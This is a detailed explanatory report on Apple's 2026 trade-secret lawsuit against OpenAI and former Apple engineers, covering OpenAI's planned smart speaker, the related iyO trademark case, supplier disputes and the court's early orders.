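The threat may have been partly a negotiating tactic. The New York Times suggested that it could become "a bargaining chip" as Apple began working with OpenAI's competitors, according to *OpenAI may take legal action against Apple over Siri’s ChatGPT integration* (Nusca, 2026). Court papers released in September refer to discussions between the companies in March 2026, InternetUA reported, although the details are partly blacked out. Apple went to court first, eight weeks after the Bloomberg report.

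## What hardware is OpenAI building?

Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's first device will be a small, doughnut-shaped smart speaker without a screen, and that it will go on sale in 2027 for more than $300. Most of the details come from journalists' unnamed sources, and OpenAI has confirmed very little. It has said that it is developing a "family of devices" and that the first will not be an in-ear device, but it has not announced a name, price or release date.

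### From io Products to OpenAI's hardware division

News of the project came out in December 2023, while Tan was still at Apple. *OpenAI calls in Apple’s iPhone design boss* (Gurman, 2023) reported that he was to join the effort and that Altman was considering launching AI devices. io Products followed in 2024. Fortune (2026) found that for a long time Tan's LinkedIn profile mentioned only an unnamed hardware start-up in "stealth mode". He changed the profile to show the OpenAI job in July 2025, when the two companies completed their merger.

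Apple says io was OpenAI's "dedicated hardware vehicle" from the beginning. It alleges that OpenAI controlled io's hiring, choice of suppliers and designs throughout the period that matters to the case. If a court agreed, OpenAI could be liable for what io did before OpenAI bought it as well as after. Apple's evidence for this is thin so far. It cites the address the two companies share and the fact that io's chief executive, Brendan Herron, has worked for OpenAI since 2023. But OpenAI could have moved io to its own address and put Herron in charge after buying it. Apple also says it is suing io by name because io might otherwise set up another shell company and keep using the disputed information.

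Ive leads the device's design, and Tan runs the division that has to turn it into a product. Apple, which sued Tan but not Ive, says Tan's division hired scores of Apple engineers in the months after the purchase.

Apple's better-known figure of more than 400 former employees covers everyone at OpenAI who used to work for Apple. In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the whole device team had just over 200 people, according to Tom's Guide's *Forget the HomePod*. Either the team grew a lot by July, or many of the former Apple employees do other work at OpenAI.

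### What the first device would do

Bloomberg first described the speaker on 14 July 2026, four days after Apple sued. Its sources called the device a new type of home computer for the AI era and said OpenAI wanted it to seem "human-like" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). People at OpenAI see it as a "physical manifestation" of ChatGPT that its owner can carry around the home, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026).

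A second Bloomberg report, in August, described the speaker's design and gave its price. The speaker is about the size of a hockey puck and runs on a battery. It has microphones, cameras and other sensors to sense its surroundings, and some of its parts move by themselves to show that it is active. Thurrott's *New Details Emerge on OpenAI’s First Smart Speaker* quotes Bloomberg as saying that OpenAI wants the speaker to "feel more alive" than existing ones.

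Like other smart speakers, it would control lights and other household devices, play music and answer questions, according to Cult of Mac. It would also learn its owner's habits and preferences over time. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), which summarises a February report by The Information, describes a facial recognition feature similar to Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it. The speaker could use such a feature to tell members of a household apart and give each of them answers based on their own information.

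In the newest report, a Bloomberg column of 6 December 2026, Gurman wrote that OpenAI was building the device around Dots, the animated characters through which ChatGPT carries out tasks for a user. *OpenAI’s Mysterious Physical Product Is Reportedly Dots-Based* (Pearl, 2026) describes Dots as a "personality wrapper" for ChatGPT's ability to operate a computer. With permission, Dots can read a person's email and calendar, and they can pay for things through ChatGPT Wallet.

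OpenAI's speaker may well depend on the ChatGPT app for some of what it does. If the speaker's owner has a meeting in another city, Dots could find the meeting in the calendar, choose a flight that arrives in time, book a hotel in a neighbourhood the owner likes and pay for both. OpenAI showed Dots arranging a trip like this in an October demonstration. On a speaker without a screen, the owner would have to approve the bookings by listening to a description or check them on another device, which for many people would be an iPhone.

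### How reliable the details are

OpenAI's court filings are the best evidence, because a company that misleads a judge risks penalties. In October 2026 it told Davila that it was developing "a new family of devices designed for the AI era", Claims Journal reported. It had given a few more details in a separate case brought by iyO, a start-up that makes a computer worn in the ear. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) records OpenAI's statements that its first product "will not be an in-ear device" and that it would sell its products on its own website. OpenAI also said in that case that the product would not be a wearable, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI had an obvious reason to stress how its product differed from iyO's, but the statements fit Bloomberg's later description of a speaker.

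Public statements by OpenAI's executives are less precise. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a July interview that a "family of devices" was "coming soon", but gave no date (Gangwar, 2026, *Not just one*). Altman has promised a "fundamentally new kind of computer". He and Ive have also said that people will want to lick and bite it, which does little to explain what it does.

OpenAI's first hardware product will be a speaker with a camera, according to Bloomberg and The Information, which have often had good sources inside OpenAI and Apple. They differ on the price. The Information reported $200 to $300 in February. By August, Bloomberg was reporting more than $300, and Android Authority (2026) gave $300 to $400. OpenAI may have added features or faced higher costs since February, or one of the reports may have been wrong.

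It is also unclear when OpenAI had its first working model. iyO persuaded a judge in June 2025 that io and OpenAI already had a "working, competing prototype", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit*. But Apple's complaint cites a November 2025 news report in which OpenAI confirmed that it had completed its "first prototypes". The two accounts may describe different versions of the device, and neither shows that the device is ready to be manufactured.

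The table ranks the main claims by the best source for each, starting with the strongest.

| Claim | Best source | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI is developing several devices | OpenAI's filing in October 2026 | Court filing by OpenAI |
| The first is not worn in the ear | OpenAI's filings in the iyO case | Court filing by OpenAI |
| Prototypes existed by November 2025 | OpenAI's confirmation, cited by Apple | Company statement |
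| OpenAI would unveil the device in the second half of 2026 | An OpenAI executive in January 2026 | Company statement of a target |
| Foxconn, Luxshare and Goertek are suppliers | Apple's complaint, which relies on published reports | Allegation in a court filing |
| The first device is a screenless speaker with a camera, due in 2027 | Bloomberg and The Information | Press reports that agree |
| It is shaped like a doughnut and costs more than $300 | Bloomberg | Press report |
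| A lamp and glasses may follow | The Information | Press report of early plans |

### The schedule and later products

OpenAI came closest to announcing a date in January 2026, when its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was on track to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He did not promise that it would go on sale by then, according to Sina's *OpenAI计划2026年下半年发布首款硬件产品* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report.

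Journalists' sources have consistently expected sales to begin in 2027. In February, The Information said customers would not get the speaker before February 2027. In July, Bloomberg reported a plan to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027, although the schedule could change (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*). Gurman's December column again said the device was coming "next year".

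As of 7 December 2026, OpenAI had not shown the device to the public, leaving little more than three weeks to meet Lehane's target. Missing the target would not necessarily delay sales, because a company can announce a product just a few weeks before selling it, as Apple does with the iPhone. Whether the lawsuit could delay the launch depends on what the court's orders cover.

Reports of later products are much vaguer. The Information described a smart lamp in development and said OpenAI was considering AI glasses. Before the speaker reports, there was also talk of a pen-like device. Cult of Mac reported that five products were in development. Large companies often develop devices they never sell, so none of these is certain to be released.

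The glasses would matter most to Apple because they could answer questions about what the wearer sees, and so could eventually replace some uses of a phone. A lamp or a speaker would compete with only a small part of Apple's business. Paul Meade, who led Apple's own glasses project, has left for OpenAI.

### Who would make it

OpenAI will need other companies' factories to build its speaker. According to Apple's complaint, OpenAI announced a manufacturing partnership in 2025 with Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, and engaged Luxshare and Goertek, two established Apple suppliers, for components. Apple took these names from published sources. One of them is a news article from July 2025, a year before Bloomberg described the speaker, so OpenAI may have changed its arrangements since.

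Component makers produce the batteries, circuit boards, cameras and other parts. An assembler puts them together, then tests and packs the finished devices. The difficult stage for a newcomer comes earlier, when its engineers have to adapt a prototype for mass production. A technician building one prototype by hand can adjust each part until it fits, but a factory making thousands of devices a day needs parts that fit every time. Engineers therefore have to decide how much each dimension may vary, build moulds and test equipment, and redesign whatever fails too often.

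The industry calls this work "design for manufacturability". Moving parts would make it harder for OpenAI because they wear out, can jam, and would have to share a space the size of a hockey puck with the speaker's battery and cameras.

Suppliers that already make small, complicated devices in large numbers know how to solve such problems, and many of them learned by working for Apple. Apple says it invests in components and production capacity years in advance and often designs the specialised machinery in its suppliers' factories, whereas competitors would buy standard equipment. OpenAI could look for manufacturers with no connection to Apple, but teaching them would probably take longer. OpenAI's engineers who came from Apple also know Apple's suppliers better than any others.

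A manufacturer may lawfully work for both Apple and OpenAI, but Apple's contracts restrict what it can do for OpenAI. Apple requires its suppliers to sign confidentiality agreements, use code names for its projects, and track sensitive parts even when they are scrapped. One partner has also agreed to use certain facilities only for Apple.

If a battery maker supplied both companies, it could sell OpenAI a standard battery or use its own skills to design a new one, but it could not make OpenAI's batteries on a machine that its contract reserves for Apple. Ownership would be less clear if one of its engineers had learned on an Apple project that swapping two steps produces fewer faulty batteries. Apple might regard that as its secret, while the battery maker might regard it as its own expertise. Such disputes are hard to avoid when two competitors share a factory.

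Apple also claims the identities of its specialised sub-suppliers as trade secrets. Foxconn's work on the iPhone can't be covered, because Apple describes it in a public court document. The claim is more plausible for a small company that makes one part and whose connection to Apple has never become public. If a former Apple employee gave OpenAI that company's name, OpenAI could save months of searching.

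Both sides' cases involve the suppliers they share. Apple alleges that OpenAI used inside knowledge to get secrets from these suppliers. According to statements collected in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026), OpenAI alleges that Apple unlawfully pressured suppliers not to work with OpenAI, and Apple calls this an attempt to distract from its own lawsuit.

### How closely it would compete with Apple

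Apple's HomePod costs $349, within the price range reported for OpenAI's speaker, and both are meant to play music, answer questions and control the home. But the HomePod is much larger and has to be plugged in, while OpenAI's speaker would run on a battery and move from room to room with its owner. The HomePod also has no camera or moving parts.

A speaker the size of a hockey puck might not interest someone who wants good sound for a living room. But someone who wants an assistant in the kitchen might well choose between OpenAI's speaker and Apple's, and the choice could depend on whether they prefer ChatGPT or Siri. An Apple home device with a screen would also let its owner look at a recipe or a list of flights, which OpenAI's speaker would not. Even so, the two could compete, because few households need two assistants on the same kitchen counter.

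People at OpenAI consider their speaker different from anything Apple is about to release, according to Claims Journal. OpenAI can therefore argue that it had no need for Apple's secrets, since plans for an iPhone would not show it how to build a doughnut-shaped speaker. This argument works best against allegations about Apple's unreleased products and is weaker against claims about batteries, circuit-board testing or metal finishes, because those methods could help a company make almost any device.

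Overlap also affects how much harm Apple can show. Apple could point to lost sales if OpenAI's speaker took customers from the HomePod. Otherwise, it would have to rely more on other kinds of harm, such as the time and money OpenAI saved or the risk that the secrets would spread. Apple calls OpenAI a "would-be competitor" in its complaint, and OpenAI has not sold a device yet.

In the iyO trademark case, OpenAI argued that its product and iyO's had little in common beyond being AI hardware. Judge Trina Thompson found them related, following an appeals court that had noted that both companies described their products as replacements for traditional computers. The trademark question was whether customers might confuse the two brands, so her finding does not settle anything between Apple and OpenAI. Still, Altman's repeated promises of a new kind of computer make it harder for OpenAI to say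 that it is only making a speaker.

### The iyO case

iyO sued OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive in June 2025, less than three weeks after they announced the purchase of io. The start-up was developing the iyO One, a $999 "audio computer" that its wearer controls by voice. It had discussed working with Altman and OpenAI in 2022, and it argued that customers would confuse its name with "io", which sounds the same.

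iyO complained that OpenAI's fame would lead people to think iyO's products came from OpenAI. Lawyers call this reverse confusion, because trademark owners usually complain that a smaller company is trading on their reputation.

On 20 June 2025 Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI from using "io" for similar AI hardware, and in December an appeals court upheld the order, as Daily Journal reported. OpenAI told the court in February 2026 that it had dropped the name. It offered to leave the temporary order in place and asked to postpone the hearing on a longer-lasting injunction until January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped ‘Io’ Name* (2026). iyO refused, saying that OpenAI had given no real assurance that it would not use the name again and that the uncertainty was driving away investors.

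Thompson granted the preliminary injunction on 23 April 2026. She was not satisfied with OpenAI's promise, partly because iyO had found that Weynorth Limited had filed eight trademark applications for similar names, and OpenAI had not explained whether it was connected with Weynorth. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI said the applications had been abandoned four days earlier, but Thompson refused to consider this because it came too late. She also reasoned that an injunction would barely harm OpenAI if it sincerely meant to stop using the name.

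iyO's other evidence included a survey in which 62.3% of respondents confused the brands. After allowing for the confusion in a comparison group, the figure was 24%, still above the 15% that iyO called the usual threshold. OpenAI said the survey was full of errors. It did better on the question of how careful customers would be. Buyers of the iyO One have to go through a custom fitting and book an ear-cleaning appointment, so they are unlikely to order the wrong device by accident. Thompson treated that point as favouring neither side, but most of the others favoured iyO.

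The injunction concerns the name, so OpenAI can still sell its speaker under another one. iyO's trade-secret claims, which it added in March 2026 along with Tan as a defendant, could be more serious. MacTech reports that iyO alleges Tan ordered an iyO One in May 2024, soon after the company's founder, Jason Rugolo, gave a TED talk about it. iyO says he then arranged dinner with Dan Sargent, who led its design and manufacturing. In the days before the dinner, according to iyO, Sargent downloaded 33 secret files and exported 17 design files in formats the company did not use, giving some of them meaningless names. iyO says Sargent has admitted taking prototypes to show Tan.

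These allegations resemble Apple's, since Apple also accuses Tan of asking people to bring their employer's parts to meetings. But neither set of allegations proves the other, and Thompson based the injunction only on the trademark claim. OpenAI has said that iyO sent it some of the information without being asked, while seeking investment. Downloading files before a dinner would not show that Tan received them or that OpenAI used them.

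iyO wants damages and a share of the value of the $6.5 billion purchase, to the extent that it came from iyO's technology or brand. As of early December 2026, the trade-secret claims appear to be undecided and the injunction still in force. OpenAI therefore faces accusations about the origins of its hardware from two companies in the same federal district, before different judges, and Tan is a defendant in both cases.

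## What does Apple say OpenAI stole, and how does OpenAI answer?

Apple accuses OpenAI of obtaining its hardware secrets from an engineer who downloaded files after leaving Apple, from job candidates who still worked there, and from Apple's manufacturers. It also says OpenAI coached recruits on getting past Apple's security checks. OpenAI replies that it neither has nor wants Apple's secrets, and that Apple has mistaken ordinary recruiting and its own loose data practices for theft. Some of these answers are strong, but the messages OpenAI has published mostly explain conduct that Apple did not complain about.

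### The six claims

In its 41-page complaint, Apple makes six claims and asks for different things from different defendants. It uses "OpenAI" to mean both the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

| Claim | Defendant | What Apple asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Misappropriation under the DTSA | Liu | Preliminary injunction |
| Misappropriation under the DTSA | Tan | Preliminary and permanent injunctions, damages |
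| Misappropriation under the DTSA | OpenAI | Preliminary and permanent injunctions, damages |
| Misappropriation under the DTSA | io Products | Preliminary and permanent injunctions, damages |
| Breach of contract | Liu | Preliminary injunction |
| Breach of contract | Tan | Preliminary or permanent injunction, damages |

Apple asks for less from Liu because his employment contract has an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private hearing. The clause lets Apple go to court for a preliminary injunction, but it may have to seek money from him in arbitration. The general list of requests at the end of the complaint does not repeat this distinction.

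The injunctions would bar the defendants from using Apple's confidential information and require them to return it and preserve evidence. Apple also wants damages for its losses and the defendants' unfair gains or, failing that, a reasonable royalty, meaning the fee they would have paid for a licence. It is also seeking exemplary damages, which punish deliberate wrongdoing and can reach twice the ordinary award under the DTSA. Apple does not specify an amount or ask the judge to ban a particular device.

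Apple sorts its secrets into five categories: product designs and plans, manufacturing processes, components, testing methods, and supply chain operations. It includes records of which employees work on which projects in the last category, because a competitor could use them to decide whom to recruit. Together the categories cover nearly everything Apple does to make a device. OpenAI called them "vague categories and catch-alls", according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI renews push to get Apple’s trade secret theft lawsuit tossed*.

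Apple answered that describing the secrets in a public filing would make them public (MacRumors, 2026). It also cited *Quintara*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, to argue that it can wait to give the details until both sides have presented evidence. That position is reasonable for a plaintiff, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how valuable most of the information is.

### Chang Liu's laptop and the downloaded files

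Liu worked on the iPhone's electronics for eight years and left Apple on 22 January 2026. Apple says he ignored its requests to arrange an exit interview, sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his equipment. He allegedly kept at least one work laptop. Within hours of leaving, he told Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague who was still at Apple, "I still have another computer".

Apple says that on about 9 February Liu tried to open its network storage, which held engineering files, and found that a bug still let him in. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Peng, who replied, "I'm ready." Over the next few weeks he downloaded dozens of files, many of them labelled confidential. They included a compilation of more than a thousand pages and a presentation on making and testing circuit boards, which listed the equipment for each test and the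 faults each machine can detect.

Apple also alleges that Peng kept Liu informed about Apple's projects for months while he was developing hardware for OpenAI. Apple says Liu helped Peng prepare for her own OpenAI interview by telling her which confidential material to study and how to copy files "to avoid trouble with the security team". He also suggested that they talk on LINE, a messaging app, to avoid detection, according to Apple. Peng joined OpenAI in April, and Apple did not name her as a defendant.

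This is the most detailed part of the complaint because much of the evidence was on Apple's own systems. Apple says it fixed the bug quickly and that the few other people affected do not appear to have taken anything.

OpenAI responded on 3 August with a public statement, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), and a set of messages between Liu and people at Apple. As Liu was leaving, a colleague spent two days trying to copy work files from Liu's iCloud account so the team could carry on without him. Four days after Liu left, the colleague asked him about product plans. More technical questions followed in February and March, and Liu answered them or suggested people who might know.

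The messages support some of what OpenAI says about Apple's habits. Apple's work was in an employee's personal account, and an Apple employee discussed the company's products with someone who already worked for OpenAI. Another Apple employee, who was added to the conversation in March, called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave the conversation.

But the messages do not explain the downloads. Liu could have answered the questions from memory, and nobody in the published conversation asks him to open Apple's network storage. The messages also have a gap between 30 January and 13 February, California time, so none dates from around 9 February, when Apple says he discovered that he still had access.

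Apple's lawyers said they had never accused Liu of answering questions from the colleague, whom they described as his former manager. In a brief quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple hits back at OpenAI’s bid to dismiss lawsuit*, they wrote that such a question "is not authorization to raid Apple's confidential repository".

OpenAI also blames Apple's systems. It argued in its motion to dismiss that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which mixed private and company files, and that people who left were not aware of their "latent access", according to Axios' *OpenAI moves to dismiss Apple's trade secret lawsuit* (2026). That may be true of many former employees, but not of Liu after 9 February if he sent the message Apple quotes, which shows that he knew about his access and found it funny.

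OpenAI also objects that Apple read personal iMessages left on company devices. Liu seems to have foreseen the problem. In the messages OpenAI published, he asks his former manager to sign him out of iMessage because "new company stuff" might appear on the laptop, and the manager promises not to look at anything else. Employees may well have a legitimate complaint about this, and OpenAI raises the matter of their accounts in its countersuit. Even so, OpenAI's August statement does not dispute the wording of what Liu wrote to Peng.

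OpenAI has a better argument about what happened to the files afterwards. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI asks for Apple’s trade secrets lawsuit to be dismissed* quotes OpenAI's motion as saying Apple does not allege that Liu "ever disclosed a file to OpenAI or used one" in OpenAI's hardware work. Apple does allege in general terms that Liu used its secrets for OpenAI's benefit. But it describes him sending links only to Peng, who was still an Apple employee, and it does not identify any work at OpenAI that drew on a particular file.

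### Tang Tan's interviews

Apple says that before Tan left, he met with OpenAI or its collaborators, discussed meetings with an important Apple supplier, and began emailing himself information about suppliers. But most of its case against him concerns how he and his team later interviewed people who still worked at Apple.

Candidates had to prepare a "Technical Deep Dive" with slides. In instructions that Apple quotes, OpenAI asked for design files, "prototypes" and an account of how the candidate chose components and worked with vendors. Interviewers also asked for "Actual parts" for a "show and tell". Tan told one Apple employee to bring parts she had worked on, such as batteries, circuit boards and shields. Another request was for housings and back glass in different colours.

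Apple also accuses Tan of using the internal code name of an unannounced product to ask, "What's the plan?" In another case, Apple says, a candidate took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project a few hours before the interview, and Tan then asked about it.

OpenAI says Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. Its lawyers argued that his interviews followed normal industry practice and that he had asked for parts anyone could buy, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). They attached OpenAI's interview guide and a website that lists Apple's code names, presumably to show that the names were not secret.

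Hardware designers often show their past work in interviews. A battery from an iPhone already on sale would reveal no secret. Apple replied that Tan had asked for internal components from the employee's confidential work, and that nobody needs a "show and tell" for products in the shops. The important question is whether candidates brought parts from unreleased Apple products, and Apple does not say in its complaint that they did.

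OpenAI accused Apple of filling such gaps with assumptions, complaining in its last brief on the motion that a request for parts "becomes assumed receipt of confidential information". Apple has some evidence that people brought parts. One candidate wrote that he was "surprised people have brought" them, because he hadn't known that staff could take them from the office. This suggests that they were not ordinary retail parts, though it does not establish that they were secret.

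Tan's alleged question about the unannounced product is harder to defend as ordinary recruiting, because a code name may have leaked onto a website while the plan behind it stayed secret. Apple does not say what the candidates revealed in reply, but it cites a message in which Liu told Peng that one of them had "fumbled" Tan's questions about a secret project.

Apple added to its allegations in August, when it asked for a preliminary injunction. It had identified 11 more former employees who might be witnesses or otherwise involved, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Asks Judge to Dismiss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026). One allegedly discussed unannounced products with Liu and Peng before Peng's interview. Another allegedly took screenshots of confidential documents before their own interview.

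According to Apple, several former employees besides Liu who now work at OpenAI contacted it after it sued, offering to return Apple devices they had kept. They may have kept them out of carelessness. OpenAI dismissed the accusations about other employees as vague.

### The guide to leaving Apple

According to Apple, Tan kept or later obtained an internal document that tells Apple managers what to do when an employee leaves. The document, marked "Need to Know", describes Apple's security checks. Tan and his colleagues allegedly gave it to recruits before they resigned. People at OpenAI called it "a checklist that Tang put together".

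Apple says OpenAI also advised recruits not to reveal where they were going and explained how to avoid the "dreaded walk out", in which Apple makes departing employees leave immediately instead of letting them work for two more weeks. OpenAI allegedly told recruits that they "won't sign anything at the exit interview" and should let it know "asap" if Apple asked them to. Apple doesn't quote enough of the message to show whether "won't sign anything" was an instruction or a prediction.

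Apple argues that the advice gave people more time with its files. It also complains that employees leaving for OpenAI did not give two weeks' notice, which is odd if OpenAI was coaching them to stay for those two weeks. The two complaints may be about different employees.

OpenAI says Tan used the document for the opposite purpose, to make sure new hires followed Apple's exit procedures, 9to5Mac reported. Apple's own description of the document gives this some support, because the document refers to the confidentiality agreement Apple's employees sign, which would have reminded recruits who read it of their duties. Apple argues that this reference also means Tan can't plead ignorance of those duties. OpenAI's explanation is much less convincing if the company told people not to sign anything, because Apple's exit procedure includes signing a confidentiality reminder.

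### The metal-finishing technique

Apple's most serious allegation against OpenAI itself, which takes up only a few paragraphs of the complaint, concerns metal finishing. Apple says it spent years developing the multi-step techniques that give its products their look and feel. An outside company helps with this work and has agreed not to do the same confidential work for anyone else. Apple alleges that OpenAI, on its own or through io, had that company use a secret technique for OpenAI's benefit after misleading it into believing that Apple had given permission.

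If this is true, somebody used an Apple secret to make something for OpenAI, which Apple can't show happened with Liu's files. Apple adds that Tan and other former executives knew about the restrictions on the company's work, which would make an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

But Apple gives much less evidence here than it does for Liu and Tan. It does not name the company or say when the company did the work, what it made, or who claimed to have Apple's permission. It quotes no messages or documents. If Apple heard the story from the company, the company had a reason to say that OpenAI had misled it, since otherwise it would have knowingly broken its contract with Apple.

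In its August statement, OpenAI denied having any of Apple's secrets but did not specifically mention metal finishing. In its motion, it argued that Apple had not plausibly alleged misappropriation by OpenAI or io. According to 9to5Mac, Apple's lawyers complained that OpenAI's motion reduced Apple's secrets to "supplier relationships" and then questioned whether all such relationships are confidential. OpenAI's point is fair for suppliers' names, but it does not address a manufacturing process. OpenAI would have a better defence if it could show that the company used its own skills, or steps already well known in the industry.

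Apple makes a vaguer allegation about a second supplier, which works on power and batteries. It says OpenAI used Apple's internal terms to ask the supplier about particular confidential components, but does not say whether the supplier answered.

### The emails of February

Apple claims that OpenAI ignored a warning in February. OpenAI disputes this and says Apple's lawyers emailed the wrong person. The emails OpenAI published do not fully support either account.

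On 23 February Gabriel Gross, a lawyer acting for Apple, emailed Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, about former Apple employees who had kept confidential information. He asked Chang to read a letter and discuss it with him. Thirteen minutes later, he emailed again to thank Chang for a phone call that had never happened. Chang wrote to Apple's in-house lawyers that Gross was lying and asked whether Gross really represented Apple. The next day Gross apologised, explaining that he had spoken to a former Apple employee named Wang and had meant the second email for Wang.

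By this account, Gross sent only the second email to the wrong person. OpenAI's general counsel therefore knew in February that Apple was worried about its confidential information, and none of the published emails addresses that worry. But Chang wrote back to Apple, and the emails do not show Gross following up after he apologised. An attachment listed with the emails is labelled as a letter to Wang, so Chang may not have received the letter Apple meant for OpenAI.

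OpenAI says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues". Gross used those words about Wang, who had offered to cooperate with Apple "in resolving any issues". Gross did not say that Apple had no other concerns. OpenAI also says Apple has withdrawn its claim that it spoke to Chang, but Apple made that claim in the mistaken email, not in its complaint.

Raconteur, a British business publication, observed that none of this bears on whether trade secrets moved from Apple to OpenAI. But the delay could affect Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, because a company that waits almost five months to sue may find it harder to argue that it is suffering irreparable harm. Apple can say that it spent the time investigating.

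### Lawful hiring and unlawful taking

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters on the day Apple sued that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is not illegal in California. But if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, he said, "that is a problem for OpenAI" (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026).

The table applies this distinction to the main allegations. The middle column assumes that Apple's facts are true, which no jury has decided.

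| What Apple alleges | If true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hired more than 400 Apple employees | Lawful | What they brought with them |
| Recruits did not tell Apple where they were going | Generally lawful | Whether they used the extra time to take files |
| Liu kept a laptop and downloaded files | Breach of contract, and misappropriation if the files held secrets | Whether OpenAI is responsible |
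| Peng told Liu about current projects | Misappropriation if she passed on secrets | What she told him |
| OpenAI had candidates bring parts | Lawful if the parts revealed nothing secret | Which parts they brought |
| Tan asked about unannounced products | Misappropriation if he obtained secrets this way | What candidates told him |
| Tan kept and shared the exit guide | Probably a breach of his contract | Whether the guide has economic value as a secret |
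| A supplier used Apple's metal finishing for OpenAI, which had misled it | Misappropriation by OpenAI or io | Whether the technique is secret, and who misled the supplier |

Liu's downloads are the best-supported wrongdoing on this list, but the wrongdoing is primarily his own. An employer can be liable for what its employees do as part of their jobs, so to hold OpenAI liable on that basis, Apple has to connect the downloads with Liu's work for OpenAI.

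Apple has failed to make such a connection before. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc*, its case against a chip start-up, Davila (2023) granted part of the defendants' request to dismiss the claims. He found Apple's trade-secret allegations against Rivos itself insufficient, according to the law firm Proskauer. A judge also recently threw out a trade-secrets claim that xAI had brought against OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants Apple’s trade-secrets case thrown out*.

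Apple has more grounds for its claims against OpenAI this time. It accuses the head of OpenAI's hardware division as well as an engineer, and it says OpenAI itself approached Apple's suppliers. If a jury believed the metal-finishing allegation, it could hold OpenAI liable without relying on Liu's downloads.

In its motion to dismiss, filed on 5 August, OpenAI argued that Apple must identify a particular secret, explain why the law protects it, and show how a particular defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. OpenAI said Apple never does all three for the same piece of information, and also fails to show that it took reasonable care of its secrets or suffered any harm. On 26 August OpenAI asked for a dismissal that would stop Apple from bringing the same claims again, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026).

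Apple's allegation against Liu over the circuit-board presentation comes closest to meeting OpenAI's own test. Apple identifies the document, explains why a competitor would want it, and says how Liu got it. In response to OpenAI's motion, Apple's lawyers argued that OpenAI was disputing the facts too early and relying on messages and documents from outside the complaint, which a judge normally cannot consider on such a motion. OpenAI has since withdrawn the motion.

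### Whether OpenAI used any of it

The public record does not show whether OpenAI's speaker, or any other OpenAI product, contains an Apple secret. Apple alleges that OpenAI "is deploying" Apple's secrets to develop devices, but it has little evidence from inside OpenAI. In its August request for an injunction, Apple warned of the harm it would suffer if its secrets "get embedded" in OpenAI's products (quoted in Fortune, 2026). It did not say it had found a secret in a finished design.

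OpenAI issued a sweeping denial on 3 August, less than four weeks after Apple sued: "We do not have, nor want, any of their trade secrets." OpenAI had hundreds of former Apple employees on its staff, some of whom had just offered to return Apple's devices, so it is hard to see how it could have been sure of that so soon. Two days later, according to Reuters' *OpenAI asks US judge to dismiss Apple's trade secrets case* (2026), its lawyers told the court that it had "no use, need, or desire" for Apple's secrets, which could be true even if an employee had taken one.

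Apple suggested that discovery would answer OpenAI's objections, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). Forensic images of Liu's devices could show whether he copied the files to an OpenAI computer or sent them to a colleague. Records from the metal-finishing company could show what it made and whether OpenAI chose that finish for its speaker. Apple could also compare OpenAI's circuit-board tests with the presentation Liu downloaded. Similar tests might only reflect the general skills of experienced engineers, but that explanation would be much less plausible if OpenAI had changed its tests soon after Liu opened the file.

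## What has the court ordered so far?

Judge Edward Davila has twice ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to give Apple documents and testimony earlier than usual. In October he said he was likely to grant Apple an injunction, and OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. He has not decided whether anyone stole a trade secret.

### Apple's request for an injunction

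The court first assigned the case at random to Virginia DeMarchi, a magistrate judge, who could have presided through trial only if every party consented. Apple appears to have refused, according to iGeeksBlog's *Apple’s OpenAI trade-secret lawsuit gets a new district judge*, and District Judge Davila took over in July.

Before asking for an injunction, Apple wrote to OpenAI and offered to hold off if OpenAI accepted five conditions. 9to5Mac's *Apple moves for preliminary injunction in OpenAI trade secrets lawsuit* reported that Apple wanted OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, halt any continuing disclosure and preserve all evidence. Apple also wanted forensic inspections of devices, cloud storage, email and workplace messages.

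The letter did not lead to a deal, and Apple filed its motion on 3 August, asking for an order barring OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing the information, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Apple argued that it could not wait for a trial because "the harm is happening now", as quoted by 9to5Mac. It said that every day without an injunction gave OpenAI more time to build Apple's information into its work.

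OpenAI filed its response on 31 August, Axios reported. Its earlier denials made the motion harder to oppose, because a company with no use for Apple's secrets loses very little if a judge forbids it to use them. Judge Thompson reasoned similarly in April, when she barred OpenAI from using the name "io". OpenAI could more reasonably object to a vague order, which might leave its engineers unsure what they were allowed to do.

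### The dispute over destroyed evidence

Apple asked for expedited discovery along with the injunction. In a federal case, the two sides normally must meet to plan discovery before it begins, and a party that wants to start sooner must show good cause. Apple said it needed to uncover "dissipating facts outside its control", meaning evidence that might disappear while it waited.

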